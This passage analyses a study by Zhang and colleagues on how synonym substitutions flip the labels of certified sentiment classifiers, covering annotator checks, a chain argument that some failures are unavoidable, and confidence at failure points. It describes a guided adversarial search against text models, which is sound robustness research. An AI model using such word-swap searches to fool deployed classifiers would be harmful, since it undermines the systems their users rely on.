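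Zhang and colleagues also had three annotators check 100 of the sentences that the guided search had found. The annotators rated how likely each sentence was to be an original, from 1 to 5. The median ratings averaged 3.87 for the test sentences and 3.63 for the altered ones, so the altered sentences read almost as naturally. Annotators also judged the sentiment before and after the synonym replacement. The sentiment stayed clearly positive or clearly negative for 85% of the test sentences, but for only 71% of the altered ones.

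In up to 29% of cases, the replacement may have changed the sentiment or made it unclear, so a change of label would not be an obvious error. The paper's examples pair "fans" with "stalkers" and "career" with "quarry". If the 71% applies to the convolutional network, about 68% of its test sentences have a neighbour on which it clearly fails. The true share could be higher, because the annotators saw only one neighbour per sentence and others might have kept the sentiment.

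### Why some of these failures are unavoidable

If a classifier were second-order robust everywhere, no listed replacement would ever change its answer in any sentence. Suppose the list linked "good" to "decent", "decent" to "passable", "passable" to "mediocre", "mediocre" to "poor" and "poor" to "bad". The classifier would have to give "a good film" the same label as "a decent film", "a decent film" the same label as "a passable film", and so on down to "a bad film", so it could not tell good films from bad ones.

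This chain is invented, but the list from Jia and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues used, does connect "good" to "bad" through a chain of neighbours. Any classifier that labels "a good film" positive and "a bad film" negative must therefore switch labels at some link, and the sentence at that link is a second-order failure. The same is true of a perfect reader who has to choose between two labels.

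The argument applies to the list as a whole, not to any particular pair. A classifier could treat "heartfelt" and "deepest" as the same word without much loss, but it can't do this for every pair at once.

A good classifier's failures should therefore occur where its answer is already uncertain. If the probability of a positive label falls from 95% for "good" to 5% for "bad" over a chain of five replacements, at least one replacement must lower it by 18 points or more. The best classifier would spread the fall evenly, so that each replacement has a small effect and the label changes only near 50%.

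The published examples roughly fit this picture. In the 14 failures that Zhang and colleagues list for the interval-trained convolutional network, its confidence never exceeds 66% before or after the replacement, and the probability never moves by more than 23 points. In nine of the 14 failures they list for an ordinary LSTM, the network goes from at least 75% confidence in one answer to at least 75% confidence in the opposite one. In one of these, replacing "old" with "longtime" in "the movie is just a pretty old monster" turns 94% confidence in a negative label into 94% confidence in a positive one.

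Counting changed labels treats both kinds of failure alike, so it hides an improvement that interval training seems to bring. But the evidence for that improvement is limited, because the two networks have different designs, the examples may not be typical, and the search stops at the first changed label, so it could have missed worse failures in the interval-trained network.

The chain argument also doesn't explain why 96% of test sentences have a failure within a word or two, since it proves only that some sentences must fail. The LSTM's lower rate of 77.5% suggests that the rate can vary a good deal between networks trained on the same list.

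If no single-word edit could change a classifier's output on any text, the classifier would have to give every text the same label, because a series of such edits can turn any text into any other. A perturbation set avoids this problem only if it divides texts into groups that allowed edits cannot connect. The typo codes of Jones and colleagues do this when all linked words share a code, but this merges words such as "at" and "about".

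A fairer test of whether certified accuracy carries over to new sentences would draw neighbours at random, discard those in which readers think the replacement changes the sentiment, and compute certificates for the rest. The random search, which comes closest to this test, found a failure for 22.3% of the convolutional network's test sentences, compared with 96.0% for the guided search.
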